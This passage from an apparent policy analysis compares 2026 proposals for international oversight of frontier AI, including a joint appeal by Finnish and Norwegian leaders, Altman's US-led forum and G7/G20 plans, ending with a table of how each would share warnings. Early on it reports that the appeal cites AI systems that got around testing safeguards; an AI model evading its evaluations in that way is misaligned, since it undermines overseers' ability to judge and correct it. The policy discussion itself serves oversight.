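Two days before the Security Council meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal by national leaders. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported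 that 21 countries and the European Commission had joined.

The leaders want compulsory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Without the United States, they cannot directly compel most of the leading developers to report to such an institution, but they could promise to pass on whatever they learn. The Netherlands is a signatory, so in the Brazilian example the Dutch government could commit to warning every country where the Dutch firm has customers.

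Altman had suggested a more exclusive arrangement in the Financial Times on 1 July, the day after Washington lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. He proposed a forum led by the United States that would set standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Countries and companies that took part and followed the rules would get access to the technology. American leadership might make the plan more acceptable in Washington. But if the forum also gave its warnings only to members, a government's decision to stay out would deprive its country's hospitals of information they needed.

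Larger forums could include more of the affected countries. Costa Rica has proposed that governments agree on compatible incident reporting and shared terms before the UN's next AI dialogue in 2027, according to a UN transcript. The G7 discussed incident sharing at its 2026 summit, where Brazil was among the partner countries, according to Brookings. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and plans to seek a single set of global safety standards there, ABC News reports. The G20 includes the United States, China and Brazil, so a warning channel agreed by its members would connect the main developers' governments with several large countries outside the Network.

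Most of these plans concern incidents, so they have the same gap as the US–China channel. They would help Brazil in the first week of the Californian company's testing only if their reporting rules counted a confirmed test result as a reason to send a warning.

The table compares the proposals that describe a channel in the most detail. None of them obliges a recipient to warn every affected country.

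| | Coordinated disclosure (2024) | Pistillo and Stix's zones | Adan and colleagues' tiers | Altman's UN request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Any finder, usually the developer | Developer, then an institute | Network members | Governments, infrastructure operators and experts |
| Recipients | US coordinator, then American defenders | An institute, then other secure institutes | Core members, with less for associates and observers | The same groups |
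| Trigger | Evidence of a dangerous capability | First sign of a precursor, before release | None set for warnings | Emerging vulnerability or threat |
| Content | Evidence and test results | The precursor reached, with sensitive details where security allows | Methods, definitions and some test results | Not specified |
| Secrecy | Only those who need to know | Rises with each zone, up to classified | Depends on the tier | Secure channels |
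| Duty to act | Lead agencies would have the task of responding | None | None in response to a warning | None specified |
| Duty to pass it on | To American defenders; abroad is optional | Institutes should alert other secure institutes | None for warnings | None specified |
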